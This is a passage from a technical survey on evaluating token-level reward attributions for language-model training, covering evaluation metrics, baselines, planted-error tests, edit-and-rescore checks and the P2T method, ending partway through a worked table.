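Averaging F1 over responses can reverse the ranking obtained by counting all errors together. A response with no errors and no flags usually scores 1, so the average favours systems that flag very little. Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 systems on translations from a 2025 competition. One that found 5.8% of the errors came last when they counted all errors together, but first when they averaged over translations. The untrained starting models in Min and colleagues' work show the same problem. The smallest scores 98.9 on error-free maths solutions, because it flags almost nothing, and 9.9 on those with errors.

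WMT (2026), the main machine translation conference, chose a primary measure for error detection that gives partial credit and counts all the errors together, weighting a minor error a quarter as much as a major one. Practice still varies. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) also counts errors together, but it accepts a one-character overlap as a match, and Perrella and colleagues' padding test is evidence against doing so.

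An evaluation can average AUC over failed responses and still count flagged spans together across responses. Error-free responses have no wrong tokens and so no AUC, and the Eval4NLP organizers left out translations that people rated as perfect. Using a single cut-off for all responses inflates F1 in the same way that pooling inflates AUC, because the flags fall mostly on responses with low overall scores. Flagging the lowest-scoring few percent of tokens in each response avoids this.

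### Long responses, late scores and missing content

AUC can be high for a long response even when the lowest-scoring tokens are all correct. Suppose six of 300 tokens are wrong, 15 correct tokens score below all six, and the other correct tokens score above them. The AUC is 1 − 15/294, or 0.95, yet the lowest 5% of tokens contain no errors. Training that penalizes only those tokens would penalize correct text. Fomicheva and colleagues added two measures that focus on the tokens ranked most likely to be wrong, because AUC can overstate performance when errors are rare.

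If six tokens in a 300-token response are wrong, flagging the lowest-scoring 10% selects 30 tokens, so even a perfect attribution has a precision of 0.20. Flagging tokens at random gives an F1 of at most 0.04, reached when every token is flagged. An F1 of 0.20 may therefore be weak or fairly good, depending on the share of wrong tokens, so a report should always state that share.

An attribution can also get a high AUC from token position. Many maths solutions have a visible error in their final result, and some redistribution rules put most of the score near the end of the response. If tokens 95 to 97 of a 100-token solution are wrong, ranking the tokens by position alone, with the last one lowest, gives an AUC of 94/97 = 0.97. Reporting the AUC separately for errors in the first, middle and last third of the response would show whether an attribution relies on position.

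The opposite problem arises when the score falls a few tokens too late. A reward model may react to a wrong number only when the equation is complete, so the drop lands on the full stop. The example has a similar pattern, with the lowest score on the token just after the error. Within-response AUC counts this as a plain failure. So does span F1, because, as *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out, every prediction that doesn't overlap the error scores zero, however close it is.

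The evaluator can align all the failed responses at the first token of an error and plot the average attribution at each distance from it, for example from ten tokens before to twenty after. A consistent dip three tokens after the error starts suggests that the reward model reacts to the error, while a flat line suggests that it doesn't. If the evaluator shifts the labels by three tokens to account for the delay, they should choose that shift on different responses from the ones used to compute the AUC. The unshifted result still matters most for training, because training on late attributions would lower the probability of a later token, such as the full stop after a wrong number, and not that of the wrong number itself.

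Omissions have no tokens to mark, so WMT gives them their own field in each submission, and the Eval4NLP annotators highlighted the source words that the translation had left out. In a test of attributions, omissions can distort the results for other errors. Suppose a response leaves out a safety warning and also gets a date wrong. A good reward model will lower the score for both, but the penalty for the missing warning has to be assigned to correct tokens, which then count as false alarms. For this reason, it makes sense to report results for responses without omissions first.

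### Cut-offs chosen on the test data

Attributions have no natural cut-off, and their scale differs between redistribution rules. An evaluator who tries every cut-off and keeps the best one will overstate F1. In the six-token example, the best cut-off flags every token below −0.25, which is five of the six, including both wrong ones. This raises F1 from 0.40 at the original cut-off to 0.57, even though the attribution ranks the tokens no better than chance.

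In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a better procedure. They repeatedly hid random tokens of a translation, had a language model fill the gaps, and scored each token by how often the model replaced it. They fixed the cut-off at 0.2 before looking at the test results. As a further check, they chose cut-offs using some translation systems and tested them on others. They also tried hiding five different shares of the tokens. Hiding 50% gave the best AUC and hiding 30% the best F1, so choosing the share after seeing the results could slightly improve whichever measure a paper reported.

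The same care applies to the percentage of tokens flagged, the tolerance, the layer an attention rule uses and even the sign of the attribution. A small set of labelled responses, kept separate from the test set, is enough to make these choices.

### What to compare an attribution with

A score means little without simple baselines. Four cost almost nothing to run:

- **Random position.** Shuffle each response's attributions among its tokens many times and average the result. For measures based on spans or distance, also slide the whole sequence along the response by a random amount, wrapping at the end, so that neighbouring low scores stay together. Full shuffling breaks up these runs and can make chance look lower or higher than it is.
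- **Last tokens.** Rank tokens by position, with the last one lowest. An attribution that can't beat this may be detecting only that errors come late.
- **Token surprisal.** Rank tokens by how improbable the language model found them. Surprisal requires no reward model, and the policy's own probabilities are already available during training.
- **Uniform score.** Give every token the same value. Its within-response AUC must be exactly 0.50, so any other result points to a bug, usually in the handling of ties. For the lowest-token test, the evaluator should break ties at random, because code that returns the first of several equal values will always pick the opening token.

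Surprisal is a strong baseline. On 8,431 Chinese-to-English translations with human error marks, Liu and colleagues' method had an overall AUC of 0.671, compared with 0.633 for surprisal from an ordinary language model. A larger language model that predicted each word from the text on both sides scored 0.624. Surprisal also had a higher overall F1 than their method. A redistribution rule with an AUC of 0.63 on similar data would be well above chance but might add nothing to the policy's own probabilities.

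For a fifth baseline, the evaluator takes the attributions from another failed response, stretches or shrinks them to the length of this one, and scores them against this response's labels. The borrowed attributions keep any general tendency to concentrate near the end but contain no information about this error. If they score nearly as well as the response's own attributions, position explains most of the result.

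### Giving the uncertainty

Tokens in the same response are not independent, since they share a prompt and a topic and several may belong to one error. A hundred responses at *BALTO*'s error rate contain about 830 wrong tokens. Suppose these belong to 150 separate errors, and tokens within each error have nearly the same attribution. The sample is then closer to 150 observations than to 830, and an interval that treats every token as independent will be less than half as wide as it should be.

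Resampling whole responses gives a confidence interval for the agreement measure. With 100 labelled responses, each repetition draws 100 at random with replacement, keeps each one's tokens and labels together, and recomputes the measure. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the 95% interval. If the policy answered each prompt several times, each repetition should draw prompts instead and keep all their responses, since answers to the same prompt often share a mistake.

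A comparison between two attributions, or between an attribution and surprisal, is more precise when both are scored on the same resamples and the difference is computed for each one, because this pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty between responses. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 paired resamples to compare their settings. With thousands of translations, they could distinguish an AUC difference of only 0.0029 from zero (95% interval 0.0015 to 0.0044).

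Most tests of reward attributions will be much smaller. If the AUC varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.25, 100 failed responses give a confidence interval of about ±0.05 for the mean AUC, and 400 give about ±0.025. Adding correct responses doesn't narrow the interval, because AUC is undefined for a response with no error tokens. Marking the same errors more finely adds tokens but few independent observations.

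## Tests with errors whose position is known

Human labelling is slow, and annotators often disagree about where an error begins. An evaluator can avoid both problems by planting a single error in a correct response and checking whether the low attributions fall on it. The evaluator then knows exactly where the error is and can compare the altered response with the original. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes by itself.

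### Does the reward model react to the error?

An attribution divides the reward model's score among the tokens, so the evaluator should first check that the error affects the score. To do this, the evaluator scores the correct and corrupted versions of each response and counts how often the corrupted version scores lower. Random guessing would give 50%. If replacing a correct date with a wrong one leaves the score unchanged at 1.4, there is no penalty for a redistribution rule to assign to the date.

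Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, built a check of this kind for long responses, modelled on needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide one sentence in a long document. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions from their benchmark at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of each response, and a similar but true or harmless one at the same place in another copy. GPT-4o wrote the false statements to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful phrases were predefined. Since both copies contain an insertion, a reward model can't identify the better one just by detecting added text.

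There is one insertion per 1,000 tokens of response length. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 per instruction, or 7,200 for 100 instructions and two kinds of error. The test set also has 7,200 pairs, so each pair probably contains a single error, and longer responses are probably tested at more depths.

Huang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter classifier from the Skywork series, which outputs a score, and GPT-4o, which outputs its verdict as text. GPT-4o did fairly well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and worse on longer ones, and it missed more errors in the middle than at either end. Length mattered less for the classifier, but the position of the error mattered a lot, with higher accuracy when it came near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may learn in training to concentrate on the later part of a text, because the two texts in a preference pair start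 with the same instruction and differ only after it.

Most redistribution rules start from a classifier like this one. If an attribution misses an error in the first paragraph, the rule may not be the cause, because the error may never have lowered the reward model's score. Evaluators can separate the two cases by reporting how many planted errors lower the score at each depth in the response, then measuring agreement only on the errors that do.

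The prefix-difference rule might partly avoid the problem. When the reward model scores a response only up to the error, the error is at the end of the text, where this classifier was most accurate. The prefix score could fall there and recover over the following paragraphs. The rule would then penalize the error but also give undeserved positive credit to the correct text after it.

### How to plant an error

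The procedure has six steps:

1. Sample a response from the policy and confirm that it is correct. In maths, a correct final answer is good evidence. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, checked 87 solutions with correct final answers and found errors in only 2 of their 369 steps.
2. Change one fact or one step. Replace a year with another year or a name with another name, so that the length and grammar stay the same.
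3. Confirm that the new version is wrong. A change from "large" to "big" is not an error, and neither is a change from one acceptable example to another.
4. Record where the change starts and ends. An editing model may alter other words too, so align the two texts and mark everything that differs.
5. Make a control copy with a harmless change at the same place, such as "signed in 1648" to "concluded in 1648" where the error copy has "signed in 1658".
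6. Score all three versions, then compute attributions for the corrupted copy and the control.

The errors in the test set should be spread from the start to the end of the responses. If most came near the end, a rule that always penalizes the last few tokens would score well. The main result should come from the corrupted response alone, because no corrected copy is available during training. The change in each token's attribution between the original and the corrupted copy is a useful second measurement, but it is an easier test because subtracting the original's attributions cancels low scores that the error didn't cause.

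Errors written by a language model may not resemble those in real bad responses. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of a good and a bad response and had a model rewrite one with the other as a reference. Bad responses rewritten to be good had an average similarity of 0.88 to the real good ones, but good responses rewritten to be bad had a similarity of only 0.73 to the real bad ones. Preference training with the degraded responses scored 18.9 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 22.4 for the improved ones. Jiang and colleagues think this is because language models are trained to write well and so struggle to imitate the subtle mistakes in a real bad answer.

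Alternatively, the policy can make the mistakes itself. Lu and colleagues cut a correct maths solution after a chosen step and had the policy write the rest at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random. They started at 1.1 and raised the temperature by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4, because a high temperature from the start produced garbled text. They kept the continuations whose final answer was wrong. In these, the first error must come after the cut, but not necessarily in the next step.

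Lu and colleagues used these solutions for training, but the solutions would also make a good test set. An evaluator could measure false blame as the share of negative credit that falls before the cut, where every step is almost certainly correct. Nobody would have to mark the exact error.

### Coloured examples

The earliest evidence that implied rewards find planted errors is a set of pictures from Rafailov and colleagues, covering three examples. One is the job-offer summary described earlier, altered to include a false salary and management position. Another adds a "busted knee" to the summary of a runner's post about shin splints, and the third adds an iPhone to a question about video cameras. They report that the trained policy picked out the wrong words in all three and gave the altered summary the lower total reward.

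In the job-offer case, the policy marked the false job title even though it came after the false salary. So the first error did not simply lower the rewards of everything after it. An attribution must avoid that effect to be useful when a response has several errors. Rafailov and colleagues describe the observations as qualitative and call for a larger study.

Lu and colleagues coloured two faulty maths solutions in the same way and found that ordinary DPO did not highlight the mistake in either. One solution computes "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4) instead of 12 − 4. The other adds the remainders of 8, 10¹⁸ and 1¹⁸ to find the remainder when 8 × 10¹⁸ + 1¹⁸ is divided by 9, although the first two remainders should be multiplied. A policy trained partly on the cut-and-resampled solutions highlighted both mistakes.

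Jiang and colleagues report a number-sorting question on which ordinary DPO assigned a lower reward to a wrong "13", but the other rewards were nearly uniform, as in the response pair described earlier.

These examples don't necessarily conflict. A reader can check a summary's mention of an iPhone against the post word by word, but 4 × (12 − 4) looks like ordinary arithmetic until the reader works out what the question asked. DPO may learn the first kind of check more easily than the second. But the policies and training data also differed, six pictures are too few to estimate a success rate, and each team chose examples that suited its argument. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to show that DPO can assign credit, and the other two teams wanted to show that their methods improve on DPO.

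Pictures also make it hard to check the sign of a token's reward. Rafailov and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both state that a darker token has a higher reward, so a wrong token that stands out because it is dark would have been rewarded. Printing the reward beside each token would show its sign.

### A concept swap with a number for every token

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, used a measurement instead of colours. They tested whether a language model given a short description of a person would react to the specific words that conflict with it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two prompts, one with a user profile (such as "morning" for the time of day) and one with the profile left empty. They then compared two nearly identical texts, in which the user is about to have either spaghetti or pancakes.

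For each token, Blair and Larson subtracted the log-probability under the empty profile from the log-probability under the full one. This difference has the same form as DPO's implied reward. They then took the absolute difference in this value between the two texts at each position and converted it to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for that text. The food word scored 4.26. Swapping chicken for tofu with a vegetarian profile gave 2.69, and swapping "less" for "more" in a phrase about strict gun checks gave 2.09. A text with two swaps, beach for mountains and surf for ski, gave 1.78 and 3.31. They found the same pattern in further examples and with a second model, Gemma 2 9B.

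The design favours the swapped word, so the numbers are less decisive than they look. Before the swapped word, both texts have the same tokens and the same context, so the difference is exactly zero. In the spaghetti example, that covers about half the text. After the swapped word, the tokens are the same but the context differs. Only at the swapped position does the token change, so that position would probably have the highest score even if the profile had little to do with the swap. Replacing spaghetti with another dinner dish would show how much of the 4.26 comes from the conflict with "morning".

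The z-scores also depend on the length of the text. In 24 tokens, roughly the length of the spaghetti example, one token can't score much above 4.8, and two equally affected tokens can't both score much above 3.3, so a lower score in a text with two swaps isn't a sign of weaker localization. The score uses the absolute difference, so it shows that the profile mattered at that word but not which of the two words it favoured.

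The experiment also differs from a test of reward attributions on errors. Its two sets of probabilities come from prompts instead of preference training, and spaghetti in the morning is unusual rather than false. Others could still reuse its format, with matched texts and a number for every token, with a reward model.

### Position tests of a critic

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* reports the most complete position tests so far. A flow language model starts with random noise at every position and refines all positions together over many steps, turning them into tokens only at the end. A second network, the critic, reads the unfinished response and predicts whether the final answer will pass a program's check. It makes a separate prediction at every position and averages them into an overall prediction. Training compares each position's prediction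 with the pass or fail result for the whole response, so the critic never gets a label for an individual token.

The first test used failed Sudoku solutions, where every cell is known to be right or wrong. The cell with the lowest reading was wrong in 62% to 65% of cases, depending on the refinement step, compared with 42% for a random cell. Within-response AUC, which uses all the cells, was only 0.56 to 0.63.

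Random choice may be too easy a baseline here. The model outputs all 81 cells, including those the puzzle supplies, which it only has to copy. If 42% of the cells are wrong, that is about 34 cells. Suppose the puzzle supplies 25 cells and the model copies them all correctly. The wrong cells are then all among the 56 that the puzzle left blank, so picking one of those at random would find a wrong cell 61% of the time. A rule that ranked every blank cell below every supplied one would have an AUC of about 0.77, well above the critic's. The exact figures depend on how many cells the puzzles supply. Repeating the test on the blank cells alone would show whether the critic can tell wrong cells from correct ones among them.

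In the second test, the researchers corrupted one token in each correct solution and recorded which position's reading fell the most. They did this for Sudoku and three other puzzles. In Countdown, the model combines four or five numbers to reach a target. Game24 is similar, with four numbers and a target of 24. In Knights-and-Knaves, the model works out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth.

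| Task | Corrupted token fell most | Chance | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 11–22% | 1.2% | 9–18 |
| Knights-and-Knaves | 23–30% | 6.5% | 3.5–4.6 |
| Countdown | 8–61% | 3.7% | 2–16 |
| Game24 | 13–26% | 5.6% | 2.3–4.6 |

All four results are well above chance, so the critic's readings do depend on where the corruption is. But in most Sudoku cases, the reading fell further at some other cell than at the corrupted one. This may be partly because one wrong digit makes other cells look wrong. Changing a 5 to a 7 can put two 7s in the same row, and a critic that lowers its reading for the other 7 has detected the contradiction but marked the wrong cell. Counting any cell in the contradiction as a hit would show how often this happens. The test is also the easier kind, because it subtracts the readings for the original solution.

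Errors lowered the total by very different amounts in different tasks. In measurements taken partway through refinement, one wrong token in a Game24 solution lowered the total by 0.89 on a log-odds scale, enough to reduce a predicted 95% chance of success to 89%. When the corruption broke the final answer, the total fell by 2.04, which would reduce 95% to 71%. One wrong Sudoku cell lowered the total by 0.03.

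The critic's total barely changed when the Sudoku cell was corrupted. This was correct, because the critic predicts the final outcome and the remaining refinement steps repaired the cell. A check that used only the total would wrongly count this as a missed error. Error agreement and outcome effect differ here too, so a planted error should lower the score only if the response is final or the error survives.

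As with the translation ratings described earlier, an accurate total did not guarantee good position scores in the arithmetic puzzles, where labels for individual steps gave the clearest evidence of the problem. In Countdown, by the fourteenth of 16 refinement steps, the critic's total had a correlation of 0.98 with the outcome, and selecting by it always gave a successful response from groups of eight with mixed results. But its readings for individual positions, scored against the step labels, had an AUC of only 0.47. At the first step the AUC was 0.22, so wrong steps tended to have higher readings than right ones. In Game24, where the total was similarly accurate, the AUC was 0.70 to 0.73.

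The researchers distinguish "position-sensitive reward estimation" from credit assignment that a person could interpret. They suggest that some localization appears without token labels because a single wrong token can be enough to make an answer fail, while no single correct token can make it succeed. This holds for puzzles with strict pass-or-fail checks, but much less for a chat response, which people may prefer even if it contains a wrong date. Localization also doesn't make the critic safe to train against, since the same critic led to a collapse in accuracy when it was kept frozen during training.

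### Planted errors may only be unlikely text

The policy generated "1648" because it assigned that year a high probability. If an evaluator replaces it with "1658", the new token is both wrong and improbable under the policy. An attribution that penalizes improbable tokens will find the error without any information about history.

This problem affects implied rewards less than raw probabilities, because implied rewards subtract the reference model's log-probability, but it doesn't go away. Suppose training only makes the policy more confident, so that each token's new probability is proportional to its old one raised to the power 1.5. The log-ratio is then 0.5 times the old log-probability, plus a constant for that position. If the original word had a probability of 0.5 and the planted one 0.001, the planted word's log-ratio is lower by 0.5 × ln(500), or about 3.1. The planted word would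 stand out clearly in a picture, even though training taught the policy nothing about errors.

Natural errors can also begin with an unlikely token. Jiang and colleagues grouped the differing tokens of bad responses into spans and tracked their probabilities during DPO training. The first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability, while the later ones had much higher probabilities because they followed naturally from the first. An attribution that mostly tracks improbability would therefore find the start of a wrong span and miss the rest. Tests with planted one-token errors can't reveal this weakness because those errors have no later tokens.

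Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing replacements that are probable under the policy, for example from its five most probable alternatives at that position. They can also plant correct but surprising text, such as an unusual synonym. If the attribution is as low on the synonym as on a planted error such as a wrong year, it reflects surprise. Ranking the tokens by surprisal, one of the baselines described earlier, shows how much of the result surprise could explain.

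### Natural errors spread

A planted error leaves the rest of the response unchanged. Suppose a correct solution has 17 × 6 = 102 and then 102 + 8 = 110. If the evaluator changes the first result to 112, the next line still starts from 102. A policy that made this mistake itself would have continued with 112 + 8 = 120.

The difference can make the test easier or harder. The reward model could detect the contradiction between 112 and 102 without doing the multiplication. But the contradiction appears only at 102, so a prefix score may fall at that token, which is correct. The natural version is consistent, so the model can detect the error only by doing the multiplication. Huang and colleagues left reasoning tasks out of their needle test because an inserted error would disrupt the logical flow.

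Rewriting everything after the planted error to match it would remove the contradiction, but it would again be unclear which carried-forward numbers to mark. Lu and colleagues' resampled solutions don't need this rewriting, because the policy's own mistakes carry forward as they normally would. The problem is smaller for factual text, where a wrong date in a list of events often doesn't affect the rest of the response, so a planted error is much closer to a natural one.

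### Detectors trained on corrupted text

Planted errors can also provide training data, because every corrupted token is already labeled. To train TLDR, a reward model for text about images, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) altered correct descriptions so that the text no longer matched the image, then trained the model to label each token as right or wrong. They reported that the model's labels made human annotation about three times as fast.

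This suggests that the marks help people in practice, but annotation speed only indirectly measures whether the model finds natural errors. A detector that marks obvious mistakes and misses subtle ones could still save a lot of time, especially if annotators stop searching once they have dealt with the marks.

A high score on held-out corruptions would not show that a detector can find natural errors either. If the same program or language model made the training and test errors, a detector can do well by learning patterns specific to that source, such as which words it tends to replace and what it replaces them with. TokenHD, the maths detector described earlier, lost much of its accuracy on another model's solutions even though both sets of errors were natural. The difference between artificial and natural errors is larger, and Jiang and colleagues' similarity scores suggest that errors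 written by a language model are not much closer to natural ones than other artificial errors are.

An evaluator can measure the transfer directly by scoring one detector on both fresh corruptions and human-marked errors from the policy in training. The two test sets need the same measure and the same share of wrong tokens. If AUC is 0.95 on the corruptions and 0.65 on the policy's errors, the corruptions were a poor substitute. The same comparison works for a redistribution rule, which needs no error labels to train. It would show whether the rule's performance on planted errors is informative about its performance on the errors that occur in training.

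## Editing the response and rescoring it with the reward model

When an attribution gives a token a negative value, the reward model should score the response higher without that token. Researchers can test this by changing the token and scoring the response again. Suppose an attribution rule gives "Sydney" −0.7 in "It is Sydney." and the whole response scores 0.1. If the score rises to 0.9 when "Canberra" replaces "Sydney", the reward model penalized the word. If the score stays at 0.1, the −0.7 doesn't reflect the word's effect on the final score. This tests the attribution's faithfulness to the reward model, so it doesn't require anyone to label the errors.

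Some redistribution rules make more precise predictions than others. Wu and colleagues' influences are predicted score changes, so researchers can compare them directly with the measured ones. A Shapley value matches the effect of blanking out a single piece only when the pieces don't interact. Attention weights can predict the size of a change but not its direction. The simplest way to compare several rules is to compute the rank correlation between each rule's attributions and the measured changes.

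Changing one token at a time is called leave-one-out attribution. *AttriBoT* (2024) notes that it takes one run of the model for each piece removed, plus one for the original text. A 300-token response therefore needs 301 runs, and a hundred such responses need about 30,000. That is practical for a one-time test but not for every step of training, so several methods estimate the result instead.

### Deletion and sufficiency

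The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for text classifiers that highlight the words behind their decisions:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the score of the full text minus its score without the highlighted words.
- **Sufficiency** is the score of the full text minus the score of the highlighted words alone.

If a classifier labels a film review negative because of the words "dull" and "overlong", deleting them should sharply lower its confidence, so comprehensiveness is high. Keeping only those two words should barely change its confidence, so sufficiency is close to zero. *ERASER* averages both measures over several amounts of highlighted text so that the scores don't depend on one cut-off.

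For blamed tokens, comprehensiveness should be negative rather than positive. If a response scores 0.4, and 0.9 without the blamed tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and a more negative value is better. Sufficiency doesn't work as well for blamed tokens, because a reward model would probably give the single word "Sydney" a low score whether or not it was the mistake. A better test is to put the blamed token into a corrected copy of the response and check that the score falls.

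Deletion tests designed to check which words support an output can also fail to check which words lower the score. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which assigns signed contributions to the words in a language model's input, uses two deletion tests that record the score over 20 steps. One ranks tokens by the positive part of their attribution, so all tokens with negative attributions tie at zero. A test of negative attributions should delete the most negative tokens first, only a few at a time. At *BALTO*'s average error rate, a 300-token response has about eight wrong tokens, but deleting the response in 20 equal steps would remove 15 tokens in the first step.

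The change in score also needs a baseline. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) compares its highlights with randomly selected words, and the same comparison works for responses if the random edits are similar in kind to the blamed one. If the blamed edit corrects a wrong year, the random edits should change other numbers in the response. If it changes a five-token clause, they should change other five-token clauses. If the score rises by 0.5 after the blamed edit and by 0.4 after a typical random one, the attribution explains little of the rise.

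Researchers should report more than one measure, because the measures can disagree. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a finding that the explanations needing the fewest deletions to change a classifier's decision may have the worst sufficiency. Comparing explanations with human highlights can't replace these tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that explanations resembling human highlights may not score well on either measure, so agreement with the highlights and faithfulness are separate questions for classifiers too.

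### Masked text is unfamiliar to the model

Deleting "1658" from "The treaty was signed in 1658" leaves an incomplete sentence, which the reward model may penalize. Suppose the response scores 0.4 with the wrong year, 0.1 with the year deleted, and 0.9 with the correct year. If we only tried deletion, the wrong year would seem to have helped the response. Deleting other numbers might lower the score to −0.3 on average. The wrong year would then look worse than the other numbers, but it would still seem to have helped.

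Replacing the chosen tokens with a mask or padding token keeps the length the same, but the result is still unnatural because ordinary responses don't contain such tokens. The tests in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead block the model's attention to the chosen tokens. This leaves every other token at its original position, but the reward model still receives an incomplete sentence. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on how tokens are removed, and that comparisons between methods should use identical edits.

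*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes a more thorough remedy, training the model to support masked input. This makes sense for a new classifier, but training an existing reward model further would produce a different model, and its scores might no longer explain the rewards the policy received.

The test should also use a different edit from the one that produced the attribution. Cao and colleagues compute their Shapley values by replacing missing pieces with blanks, so a test that uses blanks would favour their method over one based on attention. It would confirm that they calculated the values correctly, but not that the blamed words lower the reward in normal text.

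### Correcting instead of deleting

A minimal correction avoids most of these problems, since the edited response is still normal text. A program can replace a wrong date or name. Other corrections need a person or a language model to rewrite a clause, and the rewrite may change more than intended.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how much such side effects matter. They had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews so that the reviews no longer started with a vowel, a property that should not affect the reward. One review, full of typos, scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

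Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time to restore the original property, then compare the two rewrites. In their example, the second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos, and scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the estimated effect was zero. To test blame, an editor would correct the error, then put it back, and the researcher would compare the scores of those two versions. Reber and colleagues show that the side effects of rewriting cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the tested property in their effect on the reward. The first condition could fail here, because an editor asked to correct a mistake may also improve the surrounding sentence, but is less likely to do so when asked to put a mistake back.

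When a response repeats an error, every instance needs to be corrected together. If it gives the wrong year twice, correcting only one creates a contradiction, and the score might fall even if the reward model would score the fully corrected response higher.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses small edits to test explanations written in words rather than token scores. A language model reads a higher-scored and a lower-scored response and suggests reasons for the difference, for example that the higher-scored one answers the question directly. A second model then adds that feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. The reason passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

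He and colleagues tested three reward models on 300 response pairs, with three reasons per pair. Given a single reason written by GPT-4o, a judge could identify the higher-scored response 75% to 79% of the time, so most of the reasons described a real difference between the responses. But only 35% to 38% of them passed in both directions. Reasons from the best explainers, which they trained on the reward models' reactions to such edits, passed 41% to 48% of the time. Any change in the right direction counted, however small. He and colleagues also made random edits, but they report only the quality of the rewriting and not the effect on the reward, so it's unclear how often an arbitrary edit would pass.

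In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and a response that falsely suggests cattle have wings scored 0.3. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly." at the start raised the score to 3.0, even though the false clause was still there. Much of the low score therefore came from a missing sentence, but a redistribution rule can only assign the score to tokens that are present.

In the other example, a response solves 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 step by step and gets v = 24, although the correct answer is −1. The reward model gave the response 4.8, and removing the step-by-step explanation lowered the score by 3.6. A faithful attribution would therefore give the explanation a large positive reward, even though it is wrong.

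### When the repair doesn't raise the score

If correcting the penalized text leaves the score unchanged, the redistribution rule may have penalized the wrong token, or the reward model's score may not depend on the error. Correcting the span that human annotators marked distinguishes these cases, because the score should change only in the first. If the penalized text contains no error, the editor should replace it with an equally correct alternative, such as "That isn't quite right" for "That is wrong".

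| Changing the blamed text | Correcting the marked error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises | Score rises | The reward model reacts to the error. If the two spans differ, it also penalizes something else. |
| Score rises | No change | The attribution is faithful, but the reward model penalizes acceptable text and misses the error. |
| No change | Score rises | The reward model reacts to the error, but the rule put the blame elsewhere. |
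| No change | No change | The reward model misses the error, and the attribution doesn't explain the score. |

The last row includes cases where the blamed text and the marked error are the same. Such an attribution would do well in a comparison with human labels, but the reward model doesn't reward the policy for avoiding the mistake. "Score rises" should mean that the score rises more than it does after most harmless edits elsewhere in the response. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses a stricter criterion, whether an edit reverses the reward model's preference between two responses. That is useful for finding large effects, but correcting one date could affect the score without changing which response the model prefers.

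In maths, researchers should also correct the lines that depend on the error, which would otherwise stay wrong and could hold the score down.

### P2T and its gradient estimate

Wu and colleagues' method, P2T (Process-to-Token), defines blame through a replacement, so it should be the easiest rule to test. The influence of token i is

I = R(E) − R(E with token i nulled),

where E is the sequence of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the reward model, and R is the score. A positive influence means that the token raised the score, and a negative one means that it lowered it. The null token is the model's padding token, which almost never appears within a response.

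To avoid a separate run for every token, Wu and colleagues use the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each number in an embedding:

I ≈ (gradient of R at token i) · (token's embedding − null token's embedding).

The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. One forward and one backward pass through the reward model give the gradients for all tokens. P2T then divides the size of each token's influence by the total for its reasoning step to get a weight w. The token's reward is R_s + 0.5 × w × R_s, where R_s is the step's reward. Training adds this reward to the usual GRPO advantage.

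P2T therefore leaves most of the credit uniform. In a 40-token step, the uniform parts add up to 40 times the step's reward, while the attributed parts add up to only half the step's reward. Wu and colleagues chose this design because gradient estimates can be noisy.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several variants and measured average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. The full method scored 53.8.

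| What they varied | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward | Final answer only 48.0; plus the step's reward for every token 50.6; plus P2T 53.8 |
| Null token | Padding 53.8; average of the vocabulary 52.5; all zeros 51.4; end-of-turn 50.3 |
| Use of the influence | Size only 53.8; with its sign 52.6 |
| Strength of the attributed part | 53.2 to 53.8 for four settings from 0.25 to 1.0 |
| Process reward model | ReasonFlux 53.8; Qwen2.5-Math 52.4; Skywork 50.0 |

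In a separate experiment on questions with images, P2T scored 57.5 with one process reward model and 55.3 with another, compared with 54.9 for the final-answer reward alone.

The choice of null token matters more than any other detail of the attribution. With the end-of-turn token, accuracy was 50.3, slightly below the 50.6 from giving every token in a step the same reward. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token marks the response as complete, which is closely related to what the reward model scores, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. They suspect that the zero and average embeddings do worse than padding because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. These explanations are plausible, but final accuracy can't confirm them.

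Ignoring the sign is harder to justify when assigning blame. Suppose a faulty step has a reward of −0.8 and four tokens with the influences below.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reward from size only | −1.04 | −0.88 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Reward with sign | −0.56 | −0.88 | −0.76 | −0.84 |

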